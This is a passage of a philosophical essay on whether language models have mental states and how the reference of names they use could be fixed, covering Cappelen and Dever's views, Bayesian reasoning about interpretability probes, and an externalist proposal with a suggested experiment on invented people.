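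A sceptic might add that text prediction explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever ask whether "everything" includes answering questions. If it does, the sceptic has admitted that models answer questions. If it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed what was in dispute. The argument is persuasive against a sceptic who only calls the model "autocomplete", but not against one who describes the mechanism in detail and uses it to predict failures that no one who understood the question would make.

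Their complaint about "just" concerns arguments that a model has no mind because of its mechanism. By itself, it doesn't stop a researcher from arguing that a model has a mind because a board or map can be decoded from it. But the book also has a section headed "Why Mechanistic Interpretability Can't Help Us Discover Mental States of LLMs", and a rule as broad as that heading would exclude that argument too.

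If finding an internal state that works like a belief would raise the probability that a model has beliefs, then searching and not finding one must lower it, at least a little. The two changes can differ greatly in size. Suppose the probability is 50% beforehand, and that researchers would find such a state 20% of the time if the model had beliefs and 2% of the time if it didn't. Finding one raises the probability to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. Failing to find one lowers it only to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.49), or about 45%. Someone with Cappelen and Dever's sympathies could therefore consistently give successful probes a lot of weight and unsuccessful ones only a little, but couldn't ignore the failures entirely.

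### Which bearer of a name

Externalists have a more modest use for internal findings. The name "Tom Jones" can refer to a Welsh singer, the lyricist of *The Fantasticks* or the hero of a novel by Henry Fielding. When a person uses the name, her use usually goes back to particular occasions on which she heard of one of them. A model's use goes back to training texts about all three, so that history doesn't determine which one the name refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that training on text from many communities might leave the reference of a model's words quite indeterminate.

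Something inside the model could determine the choice. Stone and Stojnić describe how pre-training pushes apart the activations for the two words spelt "racket", because words such as "tennis" and "serve" tend to occur near only one of them. Pre-training should separate the singer from the lyricist in the same way. An externalist would only need to know which texts each resulting state came from. They wouldn't have to say that the states are about anybody, which is the difficult step in the argument from probes to content.

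Researchers could test this on a small model trained on invented people. Half the texts would mention a beekeeper called Ada Venn, and the other half a judge of the same name. The researchers would then train the model again with the beekeeper's home town changed, and check which of its uses of the name now come with a different town and whether the activation at the name predicts which uses those are. If the model then wrote that Ada Venn had sentenced a man to keep bees, the activation would show whether this was a false statement about the judge or about the beekeeper, or whether the model had mixed them up.

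When a model's information about a name comes from a mixture of sources, an externalist could use Gareth Evans's theory, which Koch also discusses. Evans held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. If nine-tenths of what the model associated with the name on that occasion came from texts about the judge, the name would refer to the judge. If the shares were equal, there might be no answer about whom it referred to. Evans was writing about what people know and believe, so applying his theory to a model with no mental states requires treating information in its activations as a substitute for knowledge and belief.

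A model's activations couldn't settle how many people a name refers to. A model might well keep separate states for the young Tom Jones of "It's Not Unusual" and the old man who still gives concerts, because different words surround the name in each case. Only the history of the name shows that they are the same singer.
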